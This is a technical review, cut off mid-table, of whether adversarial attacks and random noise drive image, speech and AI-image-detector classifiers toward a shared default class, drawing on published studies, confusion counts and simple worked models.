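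$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{I_{\max}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A lower PSNR means a larger change. Each drop of 10 multiplies the average squared change by ten, which multiplies the typical change by about 3.2. A PSNR of 30 means a typical change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a PSNR of 20 means about 25. PSNR measures the change over the whole image and, unlike an L-infinity budget, does not cap the change to each pixel.

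At a PSNR of 30, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in "window screen" and only 1.6% in the second most common class. At a PSNR of 20, where the change to the image is larger, the successful attacks were less concentrated, with 20.1% ending in "swing" and 10.4% in "mountain bike". The two strengths had none of their top five classes in common.

The argument about attacks and noise suggests the opposite, that an image should settle more firmly in the fallback class the further it moves from anything familiar. Two details weaken this contradiction. First, Warnecke and Rieck trained a separate filter for each strength, so the comparison changes the direction of the attack as well as its size. They suggest that the weaker penalty gave the stronger filter more freedom. Second, the percentages cover only successful attacks, so if the stronger filter succeeded nearly twice as often, "swing" would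 have received about as many images as "window screen" did.

At the higher PSNR, the top five classes included "window screen", "spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket", all objects with fine meshes or closely spaced lines. A filter that adds fine texture to every edge could well cause the network to classify a photograph as one of these objects. Warnecke and Rieck don't draw this conclusion, and the class names can't prove it, but it is a simpler explanation than a general fallback class.

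### Attacks computed for each image

Applying any of these results to FGSM and PGD is risky. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal perturbations with per-image ones, using PGD to compute both and giving both a target class. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, universal perturbations still worked to some extent after being shifted horizontally or vertically. The success rate of per-image perturbations fell to 10%, the level of chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels.

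Park and colleagues then trained new networks on images whose only link to their labels was a perturbation. Networks that learned from per-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, compared with 23.2% for networks that learned from universal ones. The two types evidently exploit different features. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) adds that universal perturbations, unlike per-image ones, affect the network's prediction more than the image does.

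However, the directions that change different images' labels do overlap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, for each of many images, the smallest change that would alter its label, and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of common directions. A random combination of the first 100 of these directions changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random change of the same L2 size. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar overlap among FGSM perturbations on MNIST.

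This overlap supports the catch-all idea less than it may seem, because attacks can share a few directions and still end in different classes. In a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest changes that flip the prediction all lie along a single line, so the overlap is as large as possible. But images of the two classes move in opposite directions along that line. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% by making it classify 3s as 7s and 7s as 3s.

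In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Zheng, Lee and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with 40-step untargeted PGD at a budget of 0.3. The network labelled 39.3% of the attacked 0s as 6 and 39.5% of the attacked 7s as 3. If these were the most common wrong labels for the two digits, as their description implies, no single wrong class received as much as 40% of either digit. They think the attack reuses strokes already in the image, making most of a 0 into part of a 6 and bending a 7 into a 3.

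This is the most relevant evidence against the first step of the argument, because a budget of 0.3 is large and the attack is the standard one. But the evidence is incomplete. The paper gives percentages for only two of the ten digits, and about 60% of the images of each digit ended in other classes or kept their label.

On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that 20-step untargeted PGD changed the prediction to cat for almost half of the dog images and to dog for over 40% of the cat images. They attribute this to the cross-entropy gradient, which mostly pushes an image towards the wrong class it already most resembles. They conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the most similar class.

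The cat and dog figures don't quite rule out a catch-all class. If "cat" were the catch-all, dogs should become cats, and cats, which have to become something else, might well become dogs. The ship and truck rows of the confusion table are the informative ones. The gradient argument is stronger than the two percentages, but it best describes the first step of the attack. After that, the result depends on whether the class that leads early stays ahead.

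The largest count of this kind comes from ImageNet. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, attacked 19,025 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They aimed each attack, either PGD or Carlini and Wagner's, at a chosen class on one network, then tested the resulting image on the other networks. They kept the 289,244 cases in which another network gave a wrong label.

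Similarity between classes explains most of these errors. In 71% of them, the new label was already among the network's five most likely classes for the clean image. Images of dogs and their relatives received another label from that group 84.6% of the time, and bird images received another bird label 71.4% of the time. A random wrong label would stay in the same group about 13% of the time for dogs and their relatives, which make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, and about 6% of the time for birds, which make up 59.

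However, this study tests a different situation from the one in the argument. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed PGD a budget of 38/255 but checked each image at every step and stopped once it became adversarial, so many of the images had probably moved no further than necessary. In the earlier example, such an attack would always end in "dog" and never reach "frog". The study is good evidence that the nearest wrong class is usually a similar one, but it doesn't show what happens after an image has gone well past that class.

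The same distinction may apply to weak universal perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a student replication by Waris Radji, found dominant labels alongside errors within categories. Its perturbation changed only 56% of the labels, far fewer than FG-UAP did. Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that as they optimised a perturbation, its influence on the output and the share of labels it changed rose together. A perturbation that changes only about half the labels might therefore leave many images with a label close to their own.

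### Few experiments vary only the budget

The published evidence for a dominant label is much stronger for shared perturbations than for attacks computed per image. A budget sweep would settle the question for FGSM and PGD. It would run the same attack on the same images at a series of budgets and count how often each class is predicted at each budget. Such counts seem to be rare, and most papers that vary the budget report only accuracy.

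Roos varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 on MNIST and tested 1,000 attacked images at each value, but his plots group all the wrong digits as "misclassified", so they don't show which digit the model predicted. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a continuous range of $\varepsilon$, but only for one image. Warnecke and Rieck counted classes at two strengths but changed the filter between them.

A useful sweep on CIFAR-10 might run from a budget of 4/255 to about 0.4, stopping before the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey image. It would need the full confusion table at each budget. If the slope account is right about FGSM, cats should first be classified as dogs and trucks as automobiles, and at larger budgets both should be classified as the same third class. Running PGD on the same images, with enough steps to use the whole budget, would show whether recomputing the gradient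 prevents that shift. On MNIST, the sweep would need to extend the counts of Zheng and colleagues to all ten digits, since their 0s and 7s still went to different classes at a budget of 0.3.

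## What random noise images reveal

The second step of the argument is that networks assign most random noise images to one class. This is much easier to test than the first step, because noise is easy to generate and no attack has to succeed. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks often assign more than 90% of noise images to a single label. The label differs between networks, though, and even when a network gives every noise image the same label, the result covers a narrower range of images than one might expect.

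### How to run a noise test

A noise test needs only a few lines of code, but published tests differ in details that can change the result. A careful test would go as follows.

1. Choose a noise distribution and state its mean and spread.
2. Keep the values between 0 and 1, like real pixels, and report how many values the clipping changed.
3. Make the images the same size as the training images, and normalise them as in training.
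4. Use at least 1,000 images, and preferably 10,000 or more.
5. Count the predicted labels for every class, including the classes that receive nothing.
6. Record the network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, for each image.
7. Repeat the test on networks trained from different random starting weights (training seeds) and on other architectures.

Normalisation is easy to get wrong. For most networks, the software subtracts the training set's mean from each pixel value and divides the result by the standard deviation before passing the image to the network. For CIFAR-10 these are about 0.48 and 0.25, so uniform noise between 0 and 1 should reach the network as values between about −1.9 and 2.1. If a researcher forgets this step, the network receives values between 0 and 1, which normally come from pixels between about 0.48 and 0.73. The test image is then equivalent to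 faint noise on light grey, so its label is a poor guide to how the network classifies full-contrast noise.

Noise can also be stronger than real images. Goodfellow and colleagues drew their noise with a standard deviation of 1, while their preprocessed CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

The number of images limits what a test can rule out. If none of $n$ noise images receives a certain label, the true share of that label is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). This bound is 3% for 100 images and 0.006% for 50,000. Small samples also give a less precise estimate of the split between two leading classes. If 77 of 100 images go to one class, its true share could be from about 68% to 84%.

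A network's confidence can fall and then rise again as an image gets noisier. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) tested networks on photographs with increasing amounts of uniform noise, and all of them became more certain again at some of the higher noise levels.

### The default class depends on the network

Dai trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and its default class was still "bird" after retraining. A VGG-16, which has a different architecture, also labelled noise "bird", and Dai concluded that the default class is probably a property of the dataset. The evidence is less precise because the paper doesn't give the number of noise images in this test or their distribution. The only noise it describes elsewhere is Gaussian, with the mean and standard deviation of CIFAR-10.

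Menn and colleagues ran a similar test on eight pretrained networks, and their results don't support that conclusion. They matched the mean and variance of their Gaussian noise to those of each dataset and used 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Default class | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet40 | cat, 100% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | DiaResNet164 | cat, 77% | bird, 23% |
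| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet110 | cat, 95% | bird, 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 | bird, 100% | none |
| ImageNet | BN-Inception | chain mail, 99.3% | prayer rug, 0.3%; two others, 0.4% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | prayer rug, 93.6% | chain mail, 6.0%; nematode, 0.4% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | doormat, 98.9% | sandbar, 1.0%; dishrag, 0.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | window screen, 78.8% | jean, 13.7%; tennis ball, 3.8%; others, 3.7% |

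DenseNet40 and ResNet56 were trained on the same 50,000 photographs, yet one labelled every noise image "cat" and the other "bird". The four ImageNet networks each have a different default class. Since the table has only one copy of each architecture, it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training seed or settings. Dai's retraining suggests that the seed matters less, but that is a single case.

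Other CIFAR-10 networks most often put noise images in a third class. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, gave 50,000 uniform noise images to an AlexNet, an older convolutional network. It put 49,971 of them (99.94%) in class 6, which is "frog" in the dataset's usual order. "Frog" was also the most common class when Goodfellow and colleagues gave their network 1,000 Gaussian noise images. They counted only the images for which the network gave some class a probability above 0.5. It classified 49.7% of these as "frog", which is too close to half to establish a default class.

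Still, only a few classes seem to be candidates for the default. The 29 images that the AlexNet did not label "frog" went to "bird" (15), "deer" (13) and "cat" (1). Goodfellow and colleagues found no confident predictions of airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. These counts include no noise images in a vehicle class, so the training data does seem to influence which classes can become the default. The ImageNet results overlap in a similar way, with "chain mail" the default class of one network and the runner-up in another, while the reverse is true of "prayer rug".

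Two further studies of ImageNet networks fit this picture, although neither ran a standard noise test. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* describes a test of each network on a million images built from small striped patterns instead of independent pixels. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each gave all million images one label. DenseNet-201 used two labels and VGG-19 used six, but ResNet-152 used 436. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks had trained on 224 by 224 images, so the test changed the image size as well as the content. The paper reports how many classes received no images, but not how the images were divided among the other classes, so it is unclear whether one class dominated in ResNet-152.

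Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested networks and people on photographs with increasing amounts of noise. They reduced the contrast of grey photographs until the pixel values lay between 0.35 and 0.65, then added uniform noise of up to ±0.35. They counted only predictions within 16 broad categories. AlexNet labelled 92.32% of the images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 85.71%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.50% "dog". With noise of ±0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled almost every image "bottle". People who saw the same kinds of images still spread their answers over the categories.

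The category that the networks predicted most often usually changed when Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast instead of adding noise, so the networks did not have a single default category for all unreadable photographs. How often they predicted each category also didn't match how common it was in the training data, so they were not simply defaulting to the most common one.

### Uniform and Gaussian noise

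Nayak and colleagues tested networks with uniform noise, whereas Menn and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues used Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, networks can assign nearly every image of either kind to one class. That class was "frog" for uniform noise and "cat" or "bird" for matched Gaussian noise, but the networks also differed, so this comparison doesn't show that the type of noise caused the difference.

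A proper comparison of Gaussian and uniform noise would give both to the same network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this with 10,000 images of each kind in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, but they measured confidence instead of counting labels. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary test images passed. With a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, 7.75% of the Gaussian images and 49.56% of the uniform ones fell below the threshold. With a ResNet, the difference was smaller and in the other direction, at 30.22% for Gaussian noise and 24.56% for uniform noise.

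There is a reason to expect the exact shape of the distribution to matter little. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies the values in a small patch of the image by a set of weights $w_i$ and adds them up. If the values are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has

$$\text{mean} = \mu \sum_i w_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 values, and the sum of 27 independent values usually roughly follows a bell curve, even if each value is drawn from a uniform distribution. The first layer's output therefore depends almost entirely on the noise's brightness $\mu$ and contrast $\sigma$.

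| Noise | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matched to CIFAR-10 | about 0.48 | about 0.25 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped | 0.5 | 0.43 |

By this reasoning, a network should usually give uniform noise and matched Gaussian noise the same label, because they differ only slightly in brightness and contrast. The clipped Gaussian noise that Zhao and colleagues used has much higher contrast, so it is the most likely of the three to get a different label. A simple test would be to vary only the width of the uniform distribution and see whether the default class changes.

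The confidence figures only partly support the idea of a fallback. One might expect low confidence if a network chose a class only because it recognised nothing. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the VGG-16 was usually less confident about Gaussian noise than about photographs. Most of the noise images passed the threshold, but a random photograph would score higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time. The network of Goodfellow and colleagues, however, gave 93.4% of the noise images a class probability above 0.5, with an average confidence of 84.4% in those predictions. They suggest that the logits of a roughly linear network grow more extreme as an input moves away from the training data, so strong noise produces high confidence whatever it looks like. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that the network has detected a bird or a frog in the noise, and it doesn't show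 that the class is a deliberate "don't know" output either.

### Why thousands of noise images count as one

The near-unanimous counts are less surprising if the network represents all noise images almost identically. Their pixels differ widely. Two uniform noise images of CIFAR-10 size are typically about 22.6 apart in L2 distance, more than 40 times the usual L2 attack budget of 0.5. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) points out that images of random pixels lie further apart than natural images of the same category, which makes it easier to train a network to give each one an arbitrary label. However, training on photographs does not teach a network to tell noise images apart, and averaging removes most of their differences.

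If a single pixel has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent pixels has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In one colour channel of a uniform noise image, with values from 0 to 1, a single pixel has a standard deviation of 0.29, the average of an 8-by-8 block has 0.036, and the average over all 1,024 pixels has 0.009, or about two brightness levels out of 255. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, such as a patch of sky or fur, and have similar values, so averaging removes much less of the variation.

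Networks average features as well as brightness. Many convolutional networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, measure how strongly each learned feature is present at each position, then average over the positions just before the last layer. If $h_k$ is the response of feature $k$ at a position $p$, and there are $N$ positions, the last layer receives

$$f_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} h_k(p)$$

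In independent noise, every position has the same statistics, apart from effects at the image's edges. Each $f_k$ therefore stays close to a fixed value, and so do the logits, which the last layer computes from these averages. As a result, the same class has the highest logit for almost every noise image. Deep layers respond to large, overlapping areas, so the $N$ responses are not fully independent and the averages vary more than the simple formula predicts.

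The same account covers networks that split their predictions. The split depends on the average gap between the two highest logits, relative to how much that gap varies from one noise image to the next. If the gap follows a bell curve, DiaResNet164's 77% to 23% split implies an average gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. For the AlexNet that labelled 99.94% of noise images "frog", the average gap would be at least 3.2 standard deviations. Neither number depends on whether the leading class has a special role in the network.

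A noise test therefore repeats nearly the same measurement thousands of times. Consider a noise image whose top half is brighter than its bottom half by 0.1 on average, a weak version of sky above ground. For uniform noise of CIFAR-10 size, that difference is more than nine standard deviations from zero and would occur less than once in $10^{20}$ images, so the test includes practically no images with even this much large-scale structure.

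Uniform noise gives every possible image the same chance, so the share of noise images assigned to a class estimates how much of the image space that class fills. The AlexNet's "frog" region fills about 99.94% of the space by volume, but nearly all of that volume is static. Photographs, drawings and pictures of blank walls take up almost none of the space, so a class could fill nearly all of it without containing any of them.

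Nayak and colleagues provide a practical measure of how little the noise covers. They trained a smaller network to copy the AlexNet's output probabilities on their 50,000 noise images, then tested it on real CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 14.38% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. A copy trained on photographs of house numbers, also unrelated to CIFAR-10, reached 40.46%. Scaling, rotating and otherwise altering the noise images during training raised the noise-trained copy's accuracy to 47.50%, perhaps because scaling makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) suggests a similar reason why noise with correlated pixels worked best for copying a digit classifier.

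The same study shows that noise images can receive other labels, though rarely. Besides the ordinary sample, Nayak and colleagues assembled a balanced set with 5,000 noise images for each of the ten classes. Six classes had received none of the first 50,000 images, which puts their rates below about 0.006%. At that rate, finding 5,000 images for just one of these classes by ordinary sampling would take more than 80 million images.

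### Unfamiliar images that are not noise

A catch-all class should also receive unfamiliar images that have some structure. Nayak and colleagues counted the AlexNet's labels for two other sets of 50,000 images. One set came from Clevr, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes, and the other contained the house numbers.

| Images | Most common label | Its share | Share labelled "frog" |
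|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | frog | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | dog | 44.9% | 3.4% |
| House numbers | cat | 54.1% | 0.05% |

"Frog" is about as clear a default class as a noise test can show, yet this network assigned it only 23 of the 50,000 house numbers. The two other sets show that "frog" is not a catch-all class, although noise alone would have suggested that it was.

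The results from Dai's two-class networks are more mixed. The cat-and-dog network classified all the noise images as "cat", along with most images from every unseen class except horses. That makes "cat" nearly a catch-all class, although some of the majorities were small (59.1% for deer).

Dai also trained a network on planes and dogs. It labelled 99.7% of noise, 95.1% of ships, 88.8% of cars and 86.0% of trucks "plane", but it labelled 85.6% of horses "dog". Resemblance explains the real images well without a fallback class, since vehicles look more like planes and horses look more like dogs. Noise may also share some feature with photographs of planes. The result also shows that noise can end in a vehicle class when the only alternative is "dog".

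With two classes, one must receive at least half of any set of images, so a majority in one class is weak evidence of a catch-all. The AlexNet results should be stronger evidence because that model had ten classes.

### One step away from the default

The main objection to treating a default class as a general fallback is that a small, directed search finds meaningless images that the network assigns to nearly every other class. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each of a set of Gaussian noise images by a single gradient step to raise the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. They counted a success if the network then gave that class a probability of at least 50%.

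One step succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. It succeeded every time for "frog" and "truck", and least often for "airplane", at 24.7%. Even for "airplane", an attacker who tries a new noise image after each failure would need about four attempts on average. The network had not confidently labelled any of the 1,000 plain noise images "truck". One step from noise still reached that class every time, so a class that gets no confident predictions on plain noise can be easy to reach from it.

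A search can also work without gradients. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved "fooling images", which people cannot recognise but networks classify with high confidence. Their program stored the best image for each class. In each round it altered a randomly chosen stored image and kept the new version for any class where that version scored higher than the stored one.

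The program represented images in two ways. In the first, every pixel started as uniform noise and changed independently of the others. In the second, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. For MNIST, both methods found unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

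On ImageNet, images with independently evolved pixels reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds of evolution, and their median confidence was 21.59%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as natural photographs, and most classes had a high-confidence image. Dog and cat breeds were the hardest classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to evolve an image that scores high for one breed without also scoring high for similar ones.

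We would expect this difference between the two methods if the averaging account is right. Changing pixels independently leaves most of an image looking like static, and building a pattern that survives averaging takes a long search. A formula that repeats a shape across the whole image changes the averages immediately. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated shapes from their images, the network's confidence often dropped a little.

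Someone who believes in a fallback class could reply that the network does detect something in these images, so the fallback would not apply. The evolved "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the evolved "baseball" has red stitching on white. This reply is fair, but it greatly narrows the claim, because the default class then becomes the label for typical noise, which contains no organised signal. A person also cannot tell by eye which images qualify. The images that Goodfellow and colleagues made still looked like noise after the gradient step, but the network labelled them "truck".

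The reply also makes it harder to apply the result to adversarial attacks. FGSM and PGD are directed searches too, and each step adds the kind of organised signal that typical noise lacks. A photograph that an attack has turned into what looks like static may therefore be assigned to the default class or any other.

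## Do attacks and noise end in the same class?

The third step of the argument is that strong attacks and random noise lead to the same class. To check this, a researcher must count the classes that one trained model predicts for attacked images and for noise, because two separately trained copies of the same architecture may have different default classes. No published study appears to have made both counts on a single object classifier.

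Menn and colleagues came closest to testing this. They counted the labels that four ImageNet networks gave to noise and also attacked the same networks, but they published only accuracy for the attacked photographs. One attack, with a budget of 0.02, reduced ResNet50's accuracy on 200 photographs from 83% to 0%. That figure doesn't show whether the errors all fell in one class or were spread over hundreds.

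Menn and colleagues found a hint of a link in their work on CIFAR-10. To make perturbations visible, they averaged many perturbations for the same image, reversed the sign and rescaled the result, which often brought out the outline of the original object. For cats the outline was hard to make out, yet the networks still labelled the result "cat". The researchers then tried plain noise, and several of the networks labelled it "cat" too. Perhaps the networks gave the unclear perturbations their default label. But these were reversed perturbations without the photographs, so the results don't show which class attacked photographs end up in.

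### Both counts on a speech network

The best direct comparison comes from a twelve-class speech-command network that Vadillo and colleagues tested with both attacks and noise. Their universal perturbations favoured "left", "unknown" or both in nine of ten runs, and "up" in the tenth. When they gave the network a million recordings of uniform random noise, it labelled all of them "silence".

"Silence" received practically none of the errors in any of the ten attacks. When Vadillo and colleagues repeated the attack while preventing the search from moving towards "left", "unknown" became the most common wrong label in nine of ten runs. When they excluded both, the most common wrong label was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. If "silence" were the label for anything unrecognisable, it should have become the most common wrong label once those two were excluded, but it did not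 in any run.

The researchers ran the noise test to check the idea that dominant labels fill large regions of the input space. "Silence" fills almost all of that space by volume, but it is a poor target class for an attack. For each of the twelve classes, the researchers built 100 small perturbations that maximised the network's confidence in that class, without using any speech. When added to real recordings, the perturbations for "left" changed 33% of the labels on average, those for "unknown" changed 30%, and those for "silence" changed 18%, the second-lowest figure.

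The network also labelled each universal perturbation, played without any speech, as the class that the perturbation made dominant. It therefore gave different labels to two kinds of meaningless sound, with high confidence in the label for the perturbation. That is hard to reconcile with a single output for unrecognised inputs. As the search for a perturbation went on, the share of recordings classified as the dominant class rose together with the network's confidence when classifying the perturbation alone (average correlation 0.91).

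Most of this evidence concerns universal perturbations, but one test started from attacks computed for individual recordings. Vadillo and colleagues extracted the main directions those attacks shared and pushed recordings along each one. For 42 of the first 50 directions, "left" and "unknown" together received more than half of the errors. When they extracted directions from the effects of random noise instead, this was true of only 16.

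There are two reasons for caution. First, the attacks had an L2 size of at most 0.1, whereas a noise recording typically has an L2 size of about 73. Testing noise of the same size as the attacks would be a fairer comparison. Second, the network may have been trained on similar noise, because the "silence" examples for this dataset usually come from recordings of background noise, in which case "silence" could be the correct label.

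### How the two labels can differ

The labels can differ even in a very simple classifier. Suppose pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and let $u$ and $v$ be the average values of two blocks of 1,000 pixels each. An invented network with three classes computes

$$z_A = u + 0.5, \qquad z_B = v, \qquad z_C = -2u - 2v$$

A typical class A image has a bright first block and a grey second block, so $(u, v) = (0.8, 0)$. A typical class B image has a grey first block and a bright second block, so $(u, v) = (0, 0.8)$. A typical class C image is dark throughout, with $(u, v) = (-0.8, -0.8)$. The network labels all three correctly.

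In uniform noise, both averages are close to 0, so the logits are about 0.5, 0 and 0, and the label is A. Each average has a standard deviation of only 0.018. A's logit exceeds that of C, its closest rival, by more than seven standard deviations of their difference, so practically every noise image gets the label A.

The attacker now has a budget of 1, and we assume for simplicity that all the pixels in a block start with the same value. The strongest attack is the permitted change that raises the loss most.

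| Typical image | $(u, v)$ after the strongest attack | Logits of A, B, C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.2, −1) | 0.3, −1, 2.4 | C |
| B | (−1, −0.2) | −0.5, −0.2, 2.4 | C |
| C | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.7, 0.2, −0.8 | A |

With equal numbers of each class, C receives two thirds of the attacked images, the largest share possible with three classes. C is the dominant label because its slopes are twice as steep. Noise is assigned to the default class, A, which has the highest logit near the middle of the input space because of the constant 0.5. In a real network, one class may have both the steepest slopes and the highest logit near the middle, but the arithmetic doesn't require it.

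An attack budget of 1 is half the range of pixel values, enough to turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The network would label that rectangle A, but the strongest attack on A and B images does not end in class A.

FGSM and PGD give a different result when they start from the original images. At the typical A image, the network assigns B a 21% probability and C only 4%, so the gradient brightens the second block, which makes B more likely and C less likely. The attack ends at $(-0.2, 1)$ with the label B. Likewise, B images become A, and C images still become A. The dominant label under these attacks is A, the same as the noise label.

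Starting PGD from random points would rarely help, because independent changes to single pixels hardly move the average of a block. An attacker who tried each wrong class as a target and kept the highest-loss result would reach C. Whether the dominant label matches the default class can therefore depend on how the attack searches, even with the same network and budget. Here, a researcher who used only PGD would conclude that they match, but a more thorough attack would show that they don't.

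### Detectors of generated images

The most explicit published case for a link between attacks and noise concerns software that distinguishes photographs from AI-generated pictures. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested the detection methods DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. All three pass an image through part or all of an image generator and measure how well the generator reproduces it, because generators usually reproduce generated pictures more accurately than photographs. The researchers fitted each method to pictures from each of four generators, producing twelve detectors, and tested each detector on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated pictures.

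White-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve detectors to nearly 0%. The detectors labeled photographs "fake" and generated pictures "real", so the two labels were about equally common.

Transferred attacks had another effect. Jiang and colleagues built perturbations against one detector and tested them on another that used a different method. They did this for all 16 pairings of the generators behind the two detectors, and the averages were all close to 50%.

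| Attack built against | Tried on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE | LaRE² | 50.39% ± 0.71 |
| DIRE | AEROBLADE | 50.00% ± 0.00 |
| LaRE² | DIRE | 52.04% ± 4.30 |
| LaRE² | AEROBLADE | 50.00% ± 0.00 |
| AEROBLADE | DIRE | 49.27% ± 1.16 |
| AEROBLADE | LaRE² | 49.93% ± 0.18 |

According to Jiang and colleagues, the attacked detectors gave every image the same answer rather than guessing, a failure the paper calls "deterministic collapse". To explain it, they tested the detectors on images of random noise. The DIRE detector trained on ADM, one of the four generators, classified 100% of them as "fake". AEROBLADE classified 100% of them as "real", whichever generator it was fitted to. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a successful transferred attack makes the input unrecognisable to the detector, which then gives its default answer. This is the catch-all explanation applied to a two-class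 classifier.

The 50% follows from simple arithmetic. Let $r$ be the share of photographs that a detector calls "real" and $f$ the share of generated pictures that it calls "real". If the test set contains equal numbers of both,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2}$$

A detector that always answers "real" has $r = f = 1$. It gets all 5,000 photographs right and all 5,000 generated pictures wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. One that always answers "fake" has $r = f = 0$ and also scores 50%. A detector whose answers have nothing to do with the truth, such as a coin toss, averages 50% too, because $r$ and $f$ are then equal and cancel out.

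The spread of the results helps to distinguish a constant answer from random guessing. Random guessing on 10,000 images gives an accuracy that typically varies by about half a percentage point between tests. AEROBLADE scored 50.00% with no visible spread, which guessing would almost never produce, so it very likely gave every image the same answer. The spread of 0.18 for LaRE² under attacks built against AEROBLADE also looks too narrow for guessing. The spread for DIRE under attacks built against LaRE² was 4.30, so some of the DIRE detectors must still have distinguished photographs from generated pictures to some extent.

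Which constant answer a detector gave can't be determined from the accuracies, and Jiang and colleagues don't report it. The explanation requires the attacks to make DIRE trained on ADM answer "fake" every time and AEROBLADE answer "real" every time, but the accuracies would be the same if the attacks had done the reverse. A test set with 80% photographs would distinguish the two cases, because a detector would score 80% by always answering "real" and 20% by always answering "fake". Even then, with only two labels, a single match would have an even chance of occurring by coincidence.

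Other results in the same paper count against the idea that the detectors fall back on a default because the input has become too unfamiliar. A photograph changed within a budget of 8/255 still looks like a photograph. Jiang and colleagues could reply that the detectors judge only the small errors in the picture's reproduction, which a small perturbation can swamp. They measured how far each kind of change moved those errors, relative to their original size. In most settings, white-box attacks moved them furthest, transferred attacks (here between detectors of the same method) less far, and random noise of the same budget least. If distance from familiar inputs caused the collapse, the white-box attacks should have produced the clearest collapse, but they reversed the labels instead.

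The transferred attacks also did not affect the detectors the way random noise did. With Gaussian noise at the same budget, DIRE still classified about 85% of the images correctly and LaRE² about 75% on the test set with pictures from the FLUX generator. Similarly, Menn and colleagues found that changing every value at random by 0.02 in either direction did not change the accuracy of object classifiers. Roos found that training a digit classifier to put uniform noise in an extra class gave it only weak protection against attacks, which also hints that classifiers respond differently to attacks and noise.

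AEROBLADE may also label noise "real" for a more ordinary reason. It has no trained classifier. It measures only the perceptual distance between an image and its reproduction, and labels the image "real" if that distance is above a threshold. Noise has no regularities for a generator to exploit, so its reproduction is probably poor, which would put the distance above the threshold.

Attacked images may end on the same side for a similar reason. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attack can increase the distance without limit but can't reduce it below zero. A transferred perturbation that disturbs the reproduction will therefore tend to increase the distance for both photographs and generated pictures. The attack and noise labels would then match because both kinds of input are hard to reproduce. A plain grey rectangle is just as unlike the training pictures but very easy to reproduce,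 so AEROBLADE would probably label it "fake".

DIRE instead trains a neural network on a map of the errors, so a single threshold can't explain why the network classifies noise as "fake". The network may have learned "fake" as a default, and DIRE trained on ADM would be a good detector for counting the labels given to attacked images.

### Labels from separate ImageNet studies

For object classifiers, the remaining option is to compare attack labels from one study with noise labels from another. Three ImageNet architectures appear in both kinds of study. In the table, the attack labels for VGG16 and DenseNet-121 come from the patterns that Ye and colleagues designed to override photographs, and those for ResNet-50 come from the filters of Warnecke and Rieck. Ye and colleagues built one pattern from ImageNet photographs, one from COCO photographs and one from 4,000 computer-generated pictures.

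| Network | Most common noise label | Most common attack labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | doormat, 98.9% | sock, 84%; church, 85%; brain coral, 86% |
| DenseNet-121 | prayer rug, 93.6% | carton, 78%; theater curtain, 74%; borzoi, 28% |
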